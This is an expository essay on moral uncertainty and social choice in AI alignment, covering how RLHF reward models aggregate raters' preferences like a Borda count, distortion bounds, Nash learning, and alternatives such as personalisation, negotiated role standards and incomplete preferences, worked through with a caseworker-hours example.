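Weighting theories by credence and weighting them by popular support can lead to different decisions. Policies A, B and C originally scored 10, 5 and 0 under the outcome theory and 0, 4 and 5 under the promise theory. If these scores are comparable, a developer with a credence of 0.8 in the outcome theory and 0.2 in the promise theory gets 8 for A, 4.8 for B and 1 for C, and chooses A. If 30% of the public holds the outcome theory and the rest hold the promise theory, weighting by popular support gives 3 for A, 4.3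 for B and 3.5 for C, so the choice is B.

The probability that a theory is true and the share of users who hold it can justify different decision rules, even when the two numbers are equal. Suppose an assistant faces 100 similar decisions with equal stakes, and the same two theories disagree about all of them. If 0.6 is the probability that the first theory is true, the assistant should follow it every time, which gives an expected 60 right decisions. Following the first theory 60 times and the second 40 times would give only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. But if 0.6 is the share of users who hold the first theory, there is a good case for dividing the decisions 60 to 40, because otherwise the minority would never get its way.

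Popular support can be evidence that a theory is true, but it is weak evidence if most people got their views from the same few sources. A good new argument should also change the developer's credence before the public has heard it.

A survey's results depend partly on how finely it divides the theories, and under some voting rules this can change the outcome of the vote. Ecoffet and Lehman considered dividing the voting budget by credence, with each vote using up budget equal to its square. At credences of 0.4 and 0.6, the largest possible vote is √0.4, or 0.63, for the deontological theory and √0.6, or 0.77, for the utilitarian theory. If we split the deontological theory into two versions with a credence of 0.2 each, their votes add up to 2 × √0.2, or 0.89, and the result reverses. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore give each theory the same budget and multiply its votes by its credence.

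### Counting moral views as well as interests

If a theory's weight depends on how many people hold it, some people may influence a decision twice. Suppose six senior and four junior employees share an assistant. Giving priority to the senior employees is worth 2 to each of them and nothing to the junior ones, for a total of 12. Taking requests in turn is worth 1 to each senior employee and 2 to each junior one, for a total of 14. If the assistant just adds up everyone's gains, it takes requests in turn.

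Now suppose the designer weights moral theories by their support among the employees. The four junior employees are utilitarians, and their theory favours taking turns by 2. The six senior employees believe that long service deserves priority, and their theory favours priority by 2 on the same scale. Priority now wins, with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 against 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for taking turns. The utilitarian total already included the senior employees' interests, and their moral view adds further weight on the same side.

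Whether this is objectionable depends on what the weights are for. If the designer uses people's moral views as evidence about which theory is true, nobody is counted twice, just as a victim who testifies isn't. Views that suit the people who hold them are poor evidence, though, so the designer should discount them. The objection is stronger if the weights are meant to give everyone equal influence on the decision, because the senior employees then get more than their share. Excluding their view altogether would also be unfair if they would hold it even as junior employees.

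A designer could avoid the problem by asking only one kind of question about each person. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) has a language model read a voter's profile and predict a vote on a policy, either as a delegate who follows that person's views or as a trustee who serves their long-term interests. A system that counted both votes would give a person extra influence when the two agree and none when they conflict.

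### Language models that combine theories

Language models can apply moral theories to ordinary sentences, so nobody has to write a reward for every situation. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained one model each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character. They combined the models' scores by variance normalisation and weighted them equally, justifying this with a survey in which 32% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. The combined system matched everyday moral judgements 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models.

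This is weak evidence that the system handles moral uncertainty well. Combining several imperfect predictors often improves accuracy, whatever they predict, and the test included no moral dilemmas. The deontological model's score was its estimated probability that an act is permissible. If the model were more confident that a small lie is wrong than that a particular killing is, the lie would count as the worse act. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that a probability isn't a measure of choice-worthiness. They also note that the utilitarian training data covered only the wellbeing of the person described, not that of everyone affected.

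Later work has made it easier to train a model on a chosen theory. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on one theory at a time and tested it on unfamiliar cases. Before training, the model's alignment scores were 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 each for utilitarianism and deontology. Training on utilitarianism reduced the scores for the other two to 0.022 and 0.014. Training on deontology also worked, though less completely, while training on virtue ethics had little effect, probably because the model already favored that theory. The scores suggest that a designer who asks a model to balance the three theories may not get equal weights, although they aren't credences.

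Other systems combine the judgements of several models or many people. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) merges the moral judgements of four language models. It reports broad agreement with people who rated the same behaviour from 1 to 6 on deontological and utilitarian grounds, although Asian and European raters sometimes disagreed. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses voting rules to combine people's changing moral outlooks, so popular support replaces credence. Its demonstration uses synthetic data and deliberately includes near-copies of some answers, which is useful because such copies can change a Borda count.

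Some recent designs leave the weighing to the model. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines how models respond to two conflicting instructions with equal authority. One of its personas is a strict Kantian, for whom lying is wrong however good the consequences. In *MET* (2026), the model chooses from a list of methods for handling moral uncertainty in each situation. For example, it can reason within the theory it finds most defensible, maximise expected value, or choose the option with the least harmful outcome.

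That choice can determine what the model does in the trolley problem with the large man. With a credence of 0.51 in the deontological theory, a model that followed only the more credible theory would do nothing. At the same credence, a model that maximised expected value would flip the switch if X were 10 and it treated the two theories' numbers as comparable.

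## The comparisons built into training on human feedback

A developer can shape a model's values by training the model on people's choices, without writing down any moral theory. RLHF works this way, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading AI labs use it. Most of the weighing of one rater against another happens in a statistical step that looks like ordinary estimation.

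### From many raters to one score

Raters see a prompt with two outputs and choose the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each output y a score r(y). The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance that a rater prefers y to z is

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, and then trains the language model to maximise

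average r(y) − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. A larger β lets the model move further, so even a small difference in scores can have a large effect on which outputs it gives. Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, which start out equally likely, and their scores differ by 0.1. Full training makes the higher-scoring output 52% likely if β is 1, and 88% likely if β is 20.

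When the developer fits the reward model, many people's choices are combined into one score for each response. The formula contains no term for who made each choice. If 60% of raters prefer y and 40% prefer z, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, the same as for a single rater who chose y 60% of the time. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. This method also gives more weight to people who label more. If Ana judges 300 pairs and Ben judges 100 similar ones, her preferences count three times as much as his.

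Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It combines raters' choices in the same way, so the results below mostly apply to it too.

### Why the scores follow a Borda count

Suppose the developer has unlimited data about one prompt and can give each output any score. Let D(z) be the share of comparison outputs that are z. Calculus shows that the fit is best when every output y satisfies

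Σ D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) × P(y beats z)

where both sums run over all outputs z. The left side is how often the model predicts that y will beat a randomly drawn output. The right side is how often y really does, which is its Borda score. The left side rises with r(y), and it is the same function of r(y) for every output. An output with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929.

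Real reward models only approximate the Borda count, because they have to score outputs that no rater has seen. They do this with parameters that all outputs share, so changing a parameter to fit one comparison affects the fit to others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one output below another even when every rater prefers the first. Many developers also replace the raters' split votes with the majority's choice before fitting. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many pairwise majority votes they win, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

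A Borda score also depends on which outputs the developer compares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If output 3 makes up 2% of the comparison outputs and the other two share the rest equally, output 2 gets the highest score, but if output 3 makes up 4%, output 1 does. Output 1 beats output 3 about 57% of the time, while output 2 beats it only 52% of the time, so adding copies of output 3 favors output 1 over output 2. Collecting more data wouldn't fix this. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, which can shift the scores in the same way.

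### What happens to strength of preference

A Borda score counts wins, so the strength of a rater's preference matters only if it makes the rater choose more consistently. Suppose a rater who prefers y to z by g chooses y with probability σ(ηg), where η measures how consistent raters are. If η is 10, a rater who prefers y by 0.1 chooses it 73% of the time, which gives y an average lead of 0.46 votes per comparison. A rater who prefers y by 1 chooses it almost every time, which gives it a lead of nearly 1 vote. A preference ten times as strong therefore has only about twice the influence.

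Shirali and colleagues show how this favours outputs that nobody strongly prefers. In their example, a third of users want long summaries, a third want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. I added the win rates, with η = 1.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first third | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the last third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
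| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the others | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries get the highest score although they have the lowest average reward. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". But this result is a fault only if the three groups' rewards are comparable. If one unit of reward for the last group is worth more than two units for the others, medium summaries have the highest total. A defender of the Borda count could also argue that a compromise acceptable to everyone is a good result when nobody knows how the groups' units compare.

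The same thing can happen with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car as their next vehicle. They inferred rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party, and then ranked the four possible answers. The Borda count put the third answer first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". Moving about a fifth of the comparisons to different answers changed the Borda winner. They selected this question from many, so it shows that such reversals occur but not how common they are. The average also relies on the groups' units being equal, which is an assumption.

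### The same votes with different totals

Comparisons can't show which output has the higher total welfare, even with only two outputs and unlimited votes. This holds even if everyone always chooses the output they prefer and all the welfare numbers are on a common scale.

| | Gain from y for the 60% who prefer it | Gain from y for the 40% who prefer z | Mean gain from y | Votes for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
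| First population | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.30 | 60% |
| Second population | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.50 | 60% |

If the aim is to maximise total welfare, the model should produce z for the first population and y for the second. A reward model scores y higher in both cases because it is trained on the same votes.

Noisy choices give some information about how strong people's preferences are, but not enough to tell which output is better on average. Suppose that η is 10 in the Bradley-Terry model, and that 31.6% of people prefer y by 1 while the rest prefer z by 0.1. The vote is tied, and the mean gain from y is about +0.25. If we swap the two outputs, the vote is still tied, but the mean gain from y is about −0.25. Halpern and colleagues note that average vote shares would reveal the mean gain only if the chance of choosing an output rose linearly with the strength of the preference, whereas in the Bradley-Terry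 model it levels off as preferences get stronger.

Shirali and colleagues nevertheless argue that average reward is the right target. Choices in their model depend only on the gaps between a person's rewards, so the zero point on each person's scale is arbitrary. As explained earlier, this rules out every way of combining rewards except adding them up. The common unit comes from assuming that people who are equally consistent about a choice have the same amount at stake.

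### How much welfare a method can lose

A method that can't find the best output might still find a fairly good one. Distortion measures how far short it can fall. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 5 means that average utility can be as low as a fifth of what was possible.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate this for raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same η and have utilities between 0 and 1. The following example reconstructs their worst case for methods in general. Suppose η is 10 and 4.8% of people give one special output a utility of 1 and every other output 0. Everyone else gives the special output 0 and every other output 0.01. Every pairwise vote is then a tie. The special output has an average utility of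 about 0.048, five times that of any other, but no method can identify it from the votes. If there are many outputs, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

This argument assumes that each rater makes only one comparison. If raters made more, a sophisticated method could look for patterns in each person's answers. The bound would still apply to RLHF and any other method that rarely picks an output that loses every pairwise vote.

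Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which is based on maximal lotteries. A lottery gives each output a probability. It is maximal if, on average, raters prefer an output drawn from it to one drawn from any other lottery at least half the time. In Condorcet's cycle, the maximal lottery gives each of the three options a one in three chance. If one output beats every other in pairwise votes, the maximal lottery always picks it.

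Nash learning trains a language model to play this game. The model's outputs compete against those of an opponent, usually an earlier or current version of itself. Training aims for an equilibrium in which neither could win more often by changing its policy. Nash learning doesn't need to give each output a single score, so it can represent cyclic preferences that a reward model would have to break. Like Nash voting, it is named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining rule.

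| | Worst-case distortion if the model can move freely | Worst-case distortion if it must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about η, and at most about η²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per rater | About η/2 | About η/2 |

These approximations hold for large η. When η is 10, Nash learning loses at most a factor of about 5, which is the best any method can guarantee, while the upper limit for unrestricted RLHF is about 25.

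The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the outputs that raters compare and those that the model produces. Suppose η is 10, and 9,998 of every 10,000 people give C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.1 and B a utility of 0. The other two give B a utility of 1 and both A and C a utility of 0. A's average utility is 500 times B's, but B beats C slightly more often than A does, because its two supporters nearly always choose it. If C appears in comparisons more than about 21,000 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C determine the scores, and B scores higher than A. If the model almost never produces C to begin with, and training can't change it much, it will then shift towards B.

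Few training sets can be as lopsided as this one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when raters compare outputs drawn from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues also cite a 2026 follow-up, with Haghtalab as a co-author, whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Worst-case bounds are a reason to prefer Nash learning when little is known about the raters, but they don't show that it usually does better. In the summary example, medium summaries beat both alternatives by 50.3% to 49.7%, so unrestricted Nash learning would also always produce them.

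### What the bounds assume about people

The bounds also depend on a comparison between people. Restricting utilities to between 0 and 1 puts everyone on one scale, with the same minimum and the same limit on how much anyone can care. Gölz and colleagues point out that this is weaker than range normalisation, since it doesn't stretch each person's utilities to fill the scale. Some people's utilities can therefore span the whole scale while other people's span only a hundredth of it.

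The worst case depends on that difference. If we rescaled each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the special output's average utility would still be 0.048, but every other output's average would rise to 0.952. The output that the votes failed to reveal would then be the worst one. A defender of the original numbers could reply that the majority's hesitant choices show how little they care, but this again assumes that equally hesitant people have equally little at stake.

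The shared zero matters too, because distortion is a ratio. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities doesn't change anyone's choices or any differences in welfare. But the special output would then have an average utility of 1.048 and the others 1.010, so picking the wrong one would reduce the average by a factor of 1.04 instead of 5. A developer who quotes a distortion bound should be able to explain what a utility of zero means.

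### Asking raters for more

Researchers have proposed several ways to learn more from each rater. None of them provides a common unit for comparing raters without a further assumption about how people respond.

The simplest problem is that raters have to choose even if they don't care. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences between people, responses that a forced choice hides, or both. An evenly split vote may mean that two camps are strongly opposed, or that everyone is indifferent and picks at random. Letting raters declare a tie would help separate these cases, though it wouldn't show which camp has more at stake.

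Two comparisons from the same rater can also distinguish strong division from indifference. If people are strongly divided, someone who chooses y will nearly always choose it or something similar again, whereas if everyone is indifferent, the second answer will match the first only half the time. Halpern and colleagues report two theoretical studies in which, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater reveal the whole distribution of preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that pairwise choices alone may not be enough to separate hidden groups with systematically different preferences.

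One of the two studies assumes that raters always choose what they prefer. Their answers then provide no unit for measuring how strong a preference is, so the researchers have to fix each person's scale in some other way. The other study assumes Bradley-Terry choices, where noise in the choices provides the unit. Noise also provides the unit when raters pick the best of three outputs, if researchers infer the strength of preferences from how consistently raters choose. Halpern and colleagues report that, in one such model, best-of-three choices can identify almost everything about how preferences vary, including which preferences tend to go together.

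How consistently people choose is an unreliable measure of how much they care. Suppose Ben chooses his favourite output 95% of the time and Ana chooses hers 72.5% of the time. If both follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same η, Ben's preference is about three times as strong as Ana's. But Ana may care as much as Ben and answer half the questions at random because she is tired. She would then choose her favourite 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5% of the time.

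Knowing which answers came from the same person is useful even without a perfect unit for comparing people's preferences. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another by the same rater is enough to partly correct DPO towards the average reward. With feedback from every type of user on every comparison, DPO-style training can find the best policy exactly, given enough data, but it has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. They prove that no training objective of this kind can use those comparisons. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computation and storage.

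Developers can also ask raters how strongly they prefer an output. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes work on the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset that uses these ratings either to require a larger gap in scores when the preference is stronger or to give such comparisons more weight in training. The ratings can show that a rater minds a dangerous error more than a clumsy sentence. But as in life-satisfaction surveys, people may use the scale differently, so one rater's "much better" may not equal another's. Raters again have a reason to exaggerate, too. Whitfill and Slocum's questions about willingness to pay leave the same problem, with dollars in place of rating points.

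Response times are harder to fake without practice, and developers can record them without extra effort from the rater. People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference, so response times can indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not show. Ana's times can show that she found one decision easier than another. To compare her times with Ben's, we have to assume that they read and decide at the same speed, or correct for the difference using questions where we already know how strongly each of them feels.

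### Who gains and who loses

Average welfare can be high even when some individuals suffer large losses. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate how training on pooled choices affects each person. They describe every option by a list of features, such as a patient's years on a waiting list, and represent each person's preferences by the weight they give each feature.

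RLHF provably has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery among raters. For each question, the lottery draws one of the people who label such questions and follows that person's answer. The result holds if the questions in training have the same distribution as those in use, and if the model chooses between options with the probabilities given by the fitted reward model. It would not hold for a model trained to favour high scores more strongly. The proof uses the same kind of condition as the Borda result, namely that the best-fitting reward model matches the raters' average choices along each feature.

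Under the lottery, raters can gain influence by exaggerating, and in this model exaggerating more always helps. Someone who honestly wavers, and chooses their favourite 73% of the time, does better by choosing it every time. If everyone already does this, nobody can gain by lying, but the answers contain no information about how strong anyone's preferences are. Noisy choices can therefore carry information about how much people care only as long as people don't exaggerate.

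Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the consequences using data on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model outputs. The language-model dataset, Community Alignment, included 2,387 people. The table shows how much lower total welfare is under a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance than under the best possible policy. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a question, so a margin of 0.66 means an average split of 83% to 17%.

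| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The lottery's loss grew as people disagreed more. RLHF would lose exactly as much only if raters always chose their favourite and each person labelled an equal share of every kind of question. In theory the loss can approach 100% when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, but none of the four datasets had that pattern.

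These percentages also depend on how Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and add up the results without rescaling them, so people who answer more consistently count for more. Their fitting method also shrinks each person's weights towards zero, more strongly for people who gave fewer answers. Someone who answered 100 questions would therefore tend to count for more than someone with identical preferences who answered 20.

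On the Community Alignment dataset, RLHF, the lottery and even the policy with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose maximising total welfare subject to a floor on each person's welfare. They prove that this is the same as maximising a weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight. On the same dataset, the floors protected everyone they were meant to protect, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

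Some of these floors don't require comparing people. We can tell from Ana's preferences alone whether she does worse than under random choice, or loses more than 5% of the most she could have gained. But setting a floor at the same number of units for everyone requires a common unit, as does choosing the policy with the highest total among those that respect the floors.

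## Designs that avoid a single overall ranking

Some researchers would do without an overall score altogether. Their designs are easiest to compare on a single case.

Suppose an AI system has to divide 100 hours of a town's caseworker time each month between 20 people who care for disabled relatives and 30 people recovering from addiction. The carers could use 70 hours and the recovery group 60. An aggregator, someone who adds everyone's gains into one score, needs to know how much good an hour does in each group. If an hour always does twice as much good for the carers as for the recovery group, the carers get 70 hours and the recovery group gets 30. If it always does half as much, the carers get 40 and the recovery group gets 60.

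### A separate assistant for each person

The town could give all 50 people their own AI assistant. Each assistant would learn its user's preferences and follow them, within limits that apply to everybody. A devout carer and a secular one could then get different advice about grief without anyone having to decide whose outlook is better. The users who disagreed about summaries could also each have the length they like.

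Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that disagreement does little harm when a system hardly affects anyone but its user. Parties who can't agree on a shared system can each run their own, and they lose only the benefits of sharing.

The shared limits still involve comparisons between people. Suppose one person finds wearing a mask slightly inconvenient, but someone else will become severely ill if that person doesn't wear one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the second person's preference should clearly count for more, but that any such comparison needs a moral justification. A developer who forbids assistants from helping with "serious harm" makes many of these judgements in advance.

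Personalisation stops helping when users compete for the same hours. The 50 assistants would together ask for 130 hours when only 100 are available, however well each assistant knew its user. Personalisation could make the competition worse, because an assistant that knows its user well can write a more persuasive application. If the town served requests in order of arrival, the people with the fastest assistants would get the most help. Personalisation also can't satisfy a carer who believes that people with addictions deserve less support, because acting on that belief would take hours from someone else.

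### Principles acceptable from different outlooks

The town could look for a rule that people with different moral views would accept. Gabriel argues that this is a better aim than finding the true moral theory. Someone who found that theory probably still couldn't persuade everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He thinks a moral parliament has the same problem, because its user would have to convince people with different credences.

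Gabriel's alternative comes from Rawls, who described an "overlapping consensus" in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example. Some people support these rights because they think human life is sacred, some because they see the rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they expect the rights to increase welfare. The designer has the system follow the principles that these outlooks share.

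Rights against harm have wide support, but they only rule out certain actions and don't set priorities among goals. They might stop the town's system from revealing someone's addiction to an employer, yet they permit every division of the 100 hours. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but, as Gabriel notes, have much less support worldwide. If everyone had a right to 1.5 hours, the carers would get 30 hours and the recovery group 45, leaving 25 to divide. A right to 2 hours would use up all 100 and give the carers 40. Whoever sets the minimum therefore decides much or all of the trade-off.

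People may also agree on a principle but disagree about what it means. In the town's case, "fair" has at least four plausible meanings. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents by Jobin and colleagues. The review found that the documents converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed substantially in how they interpreted them. The largest share of the documents came from companies, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented.

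| Meaning of "fair" | Hours for carers | Hours for recovery group |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of hours for each group | 50 | 50 |
| The same number of hours for each person | 40 | 60 |
| The same share of what each group could use | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| The same number of unmet hours for each group | 55 | 45 |

Both groups could sincerely promise to be fair and still disagree about 15 hours. When they choose what "fair" means, they also decide who goes without, even if nobody asks how much good an hour does.

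One argument for agreed principles is that nobody has the authority to set the weights in a sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a single system acting on humanity's combined preferences would probably lead to a "tyranny of creator values". Supporters of aggregation can reply that writing a rule for the hours and deciding which outlooks count as reasonable also take authority, and that if the two groups can negotiate a rule, they can negotiate weights too.

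Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a way of comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible because a 55–45 split applies only to caseworkers' time, while a weight on carers' welfare would affect every decision the town makes. But people may agree partly because the norms are vaguely worded. If so, the dispute will return when the system has to produce a number.

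Another argument appeals to the separateness of persons. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society like a single person. Someone may sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but when the loss falls on one person and the gain on another, the gain doesn't compensate the person who loses. Suppose someone in recovery needs four hours of help to get through a crisis. Spreading those hours over the other 49 people would give each about five extra minutes. Adding up the benefits would favour this if five minutes did each of them more than 1/49 as much good as the four hours would do the person in crisis, but a right to crisis support would rule it out.

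The aggregator can respond by giving more weight to large losses or to people who are badly off, and can also point out that the other 49 are separate persons too. If six people were in crisis and the hours could help either one of them or the other five, respect for separate persons would hardly be a reason to help the one. A right to crisis support needs a further rule for such cases, and such a rule is hard to write without considering how many people each option helps.

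### Standards for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards for its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. Self-driving cars, for example, would follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance. When a user faced a hard choice, the assistant would help them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option was best.

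They argue that RLHF already partly works this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than what would benefit them personally, so adding up their judgements doesn't necessarily measure anyone's welfare. If most raters don't notice that an image demeans a minority, the majority's verdict on harm will be wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could choose raters from the people a harm would affect most. They could give some people a veto, so that copyright holders could block a model from reproducing their stories even if most users would enjoy it. In cases of serious disagreement, they could give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. But finding the strongest objection requires an interpersonal comparison of how strongly people object.

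In the town's case, a system acting as the carers' advocate should ask for 70 hours, while one working for the town should be impartial and explain its decisions. These requirements would stop the town's system from quietly favouring a group its operator likes. But impartial roles have different standards. A triage nurse treats the most urgent cases first, a clerk with a waiting list follows order of arrival, and a training programme may select the people likely to progress most. The town has to decide which of these its system should resemble, and its choice can determine who gets help.

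If the groups can't agree on a standard, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let the system follow norms that the groups would hypothetically agree on. Predicting such an agreement may require a disagreement point, as in bargaining, which is the outcome if no agreement is reached. The groups could dispute that too.

An aggregator can accept role standards as practical rules and still judge them by their effect on total welfare. For example, a judge who follows the law may do more good than one who tries to maximise welfare in each case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a system's decision procedure from the standard that makes its decisions right. They accept that negotiated principles might be defended in a similar way, but they think the principles are attractive because people can adopt them without agreeing on which consequences are better. This is an advantage for a town whose residents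 disagree about welfare, though it doesn't help them choose between the nurse's standard and the clerk's.

### Richer descriptions of values and institutions

The groups might conflict less if the system understood what they wanted the hours for. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises two common ways of representing values. A preference ordering can't distinguish a lasting value from an addiction or the effect of social pressure. A written instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values and to shared norms.

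They also want to align institutions along with AI systems, because values can get lost between the two. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform and then "quarterly revenue" in the market. Similarly, if the town measured its service by the number of cases closed, the system would favour whichever group had the quicker cases.

Interviews might show that many carers mainly want someone they trust to sit with their relative while they sleep. If trained volunteers could do this in place of 20 caseworker hours, the two groups would want 110 hours instead of 130, and the shortage would fall from 30 hours to 10. Both groups could be better off without anyone comparing their gains, but someone would still have to decide how to split the remaining shortage between them.

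The institutions that Edelman and colleagues propose also involve comparisons between people. One is an AI intermediary that negotiates for thousands of customers and pays suppliers according to how much they help those customers flourish. If the town paid caseworkers a fixed amount for each person whose life improved, one person's improvement would count the same as another's. Caseworkers would also have a reason to choose the people who were easiest to help.

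Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", but report an encouraging result from a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. Participants considered how ChatGPT should respond in difficult situations, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who began by citing the Bible against abortion came to emphasise giving the girl chances to consult mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and an algorithm used these judgements to find the winning values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

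This is evidence that people who disagree about a divisive subject can accept a shared result. It is weaker evidence about dividing scarce resources, because participants whose values lost didn't have to give up anything like a caseworker's time. The 89% also covers the whole sample, so approval may have been lower among those participants. And the figure doesn't show that a simple vote would have seemed less fair. The method combines many people's judgements about wisdom, rather than their preferences, into a collective result.

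### Keeping several utilities apart

An AI system could decline to rank the options. One reason is that values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Neither option may seem better, but they needn't be equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary abroad would make moving the better choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

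Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, represent a person with conflicting aims by a vector, a list of separate utilities. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. If neither option dominates, the system leaves them unranked. Benavoli and colleagues mainly discuss one person, but the utilities can instead represent two groups.

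In the town's case, we can measure each group's utility by the hours it can use. Dominance rules out giving the carers more than 70 hours or the recovery group more than 60, since neither group could use the extra hours. This leaves every division that gives the carers between 40 and 70 hours, and none of these dominates another.

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the existing arrangement stays in place unless an alternative is better in this sense. Suppose an old contract reserves 80 hours for the carers. The system can move the 10 unused hours to the recovery group, but then it stops at 70–30. If the contract had given the carers 40 hours, the system would have stayed at 40–60. The 30-hour difference comes entirely from the old contract. The system could instead ask the town council to choose, but then the council has to make the comparison.

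Leaving options unranked can still be better than forcing a choice. Suppose a council officer gives the carers' hours an average weight of 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between decisions, and gives the remaining weight to the recovery group's hours. She prefers a 70–30 split to 40–60 whenever the carers' weight is above 0.5, which happens about 84% of the time. She also prefers 56–44 to 55–45 about 84% of the time, although only one hour moves between the groups. A reward model that treats inconsistent choices as a sign of weak preference would infer the same strength of preference from both comparisons.

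Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing a rational person to choose between options she finds incomparable can make her look error-prone. An AI system that was certain about her utilities would then never have a reason to defer to her. Letting her report that the options are incomparable removes this source of apparent error.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider ranking the utilities in strict order, with the second used only to break ties, as in the absolutist theory of lying. They use this to make an AI system obey a shutdown command before pursuing its task. A strict order avoids the problems of adding a bonus for obeying, since enough tasks could outweigh a finite bonus and an infinite bonus would make all tasks look equally good.

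A strict order would work less well for the town. If preventing crises came first, and each extra hour reduced the risk of a crisis even slightly more in the recovery group than among the carers, the recovery group would get all 60 hours it could use. The strict order implies an extreme comparison, because no amount of ordinary help for carers could outweigh the smallest reduction in that risk. Benavoli and colleagues see a similar problem with an absolute rule against killing, which might forbid a robot to drive because any drive could cause a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is better suited to strict priority because it is clear when the system has obeyed it.

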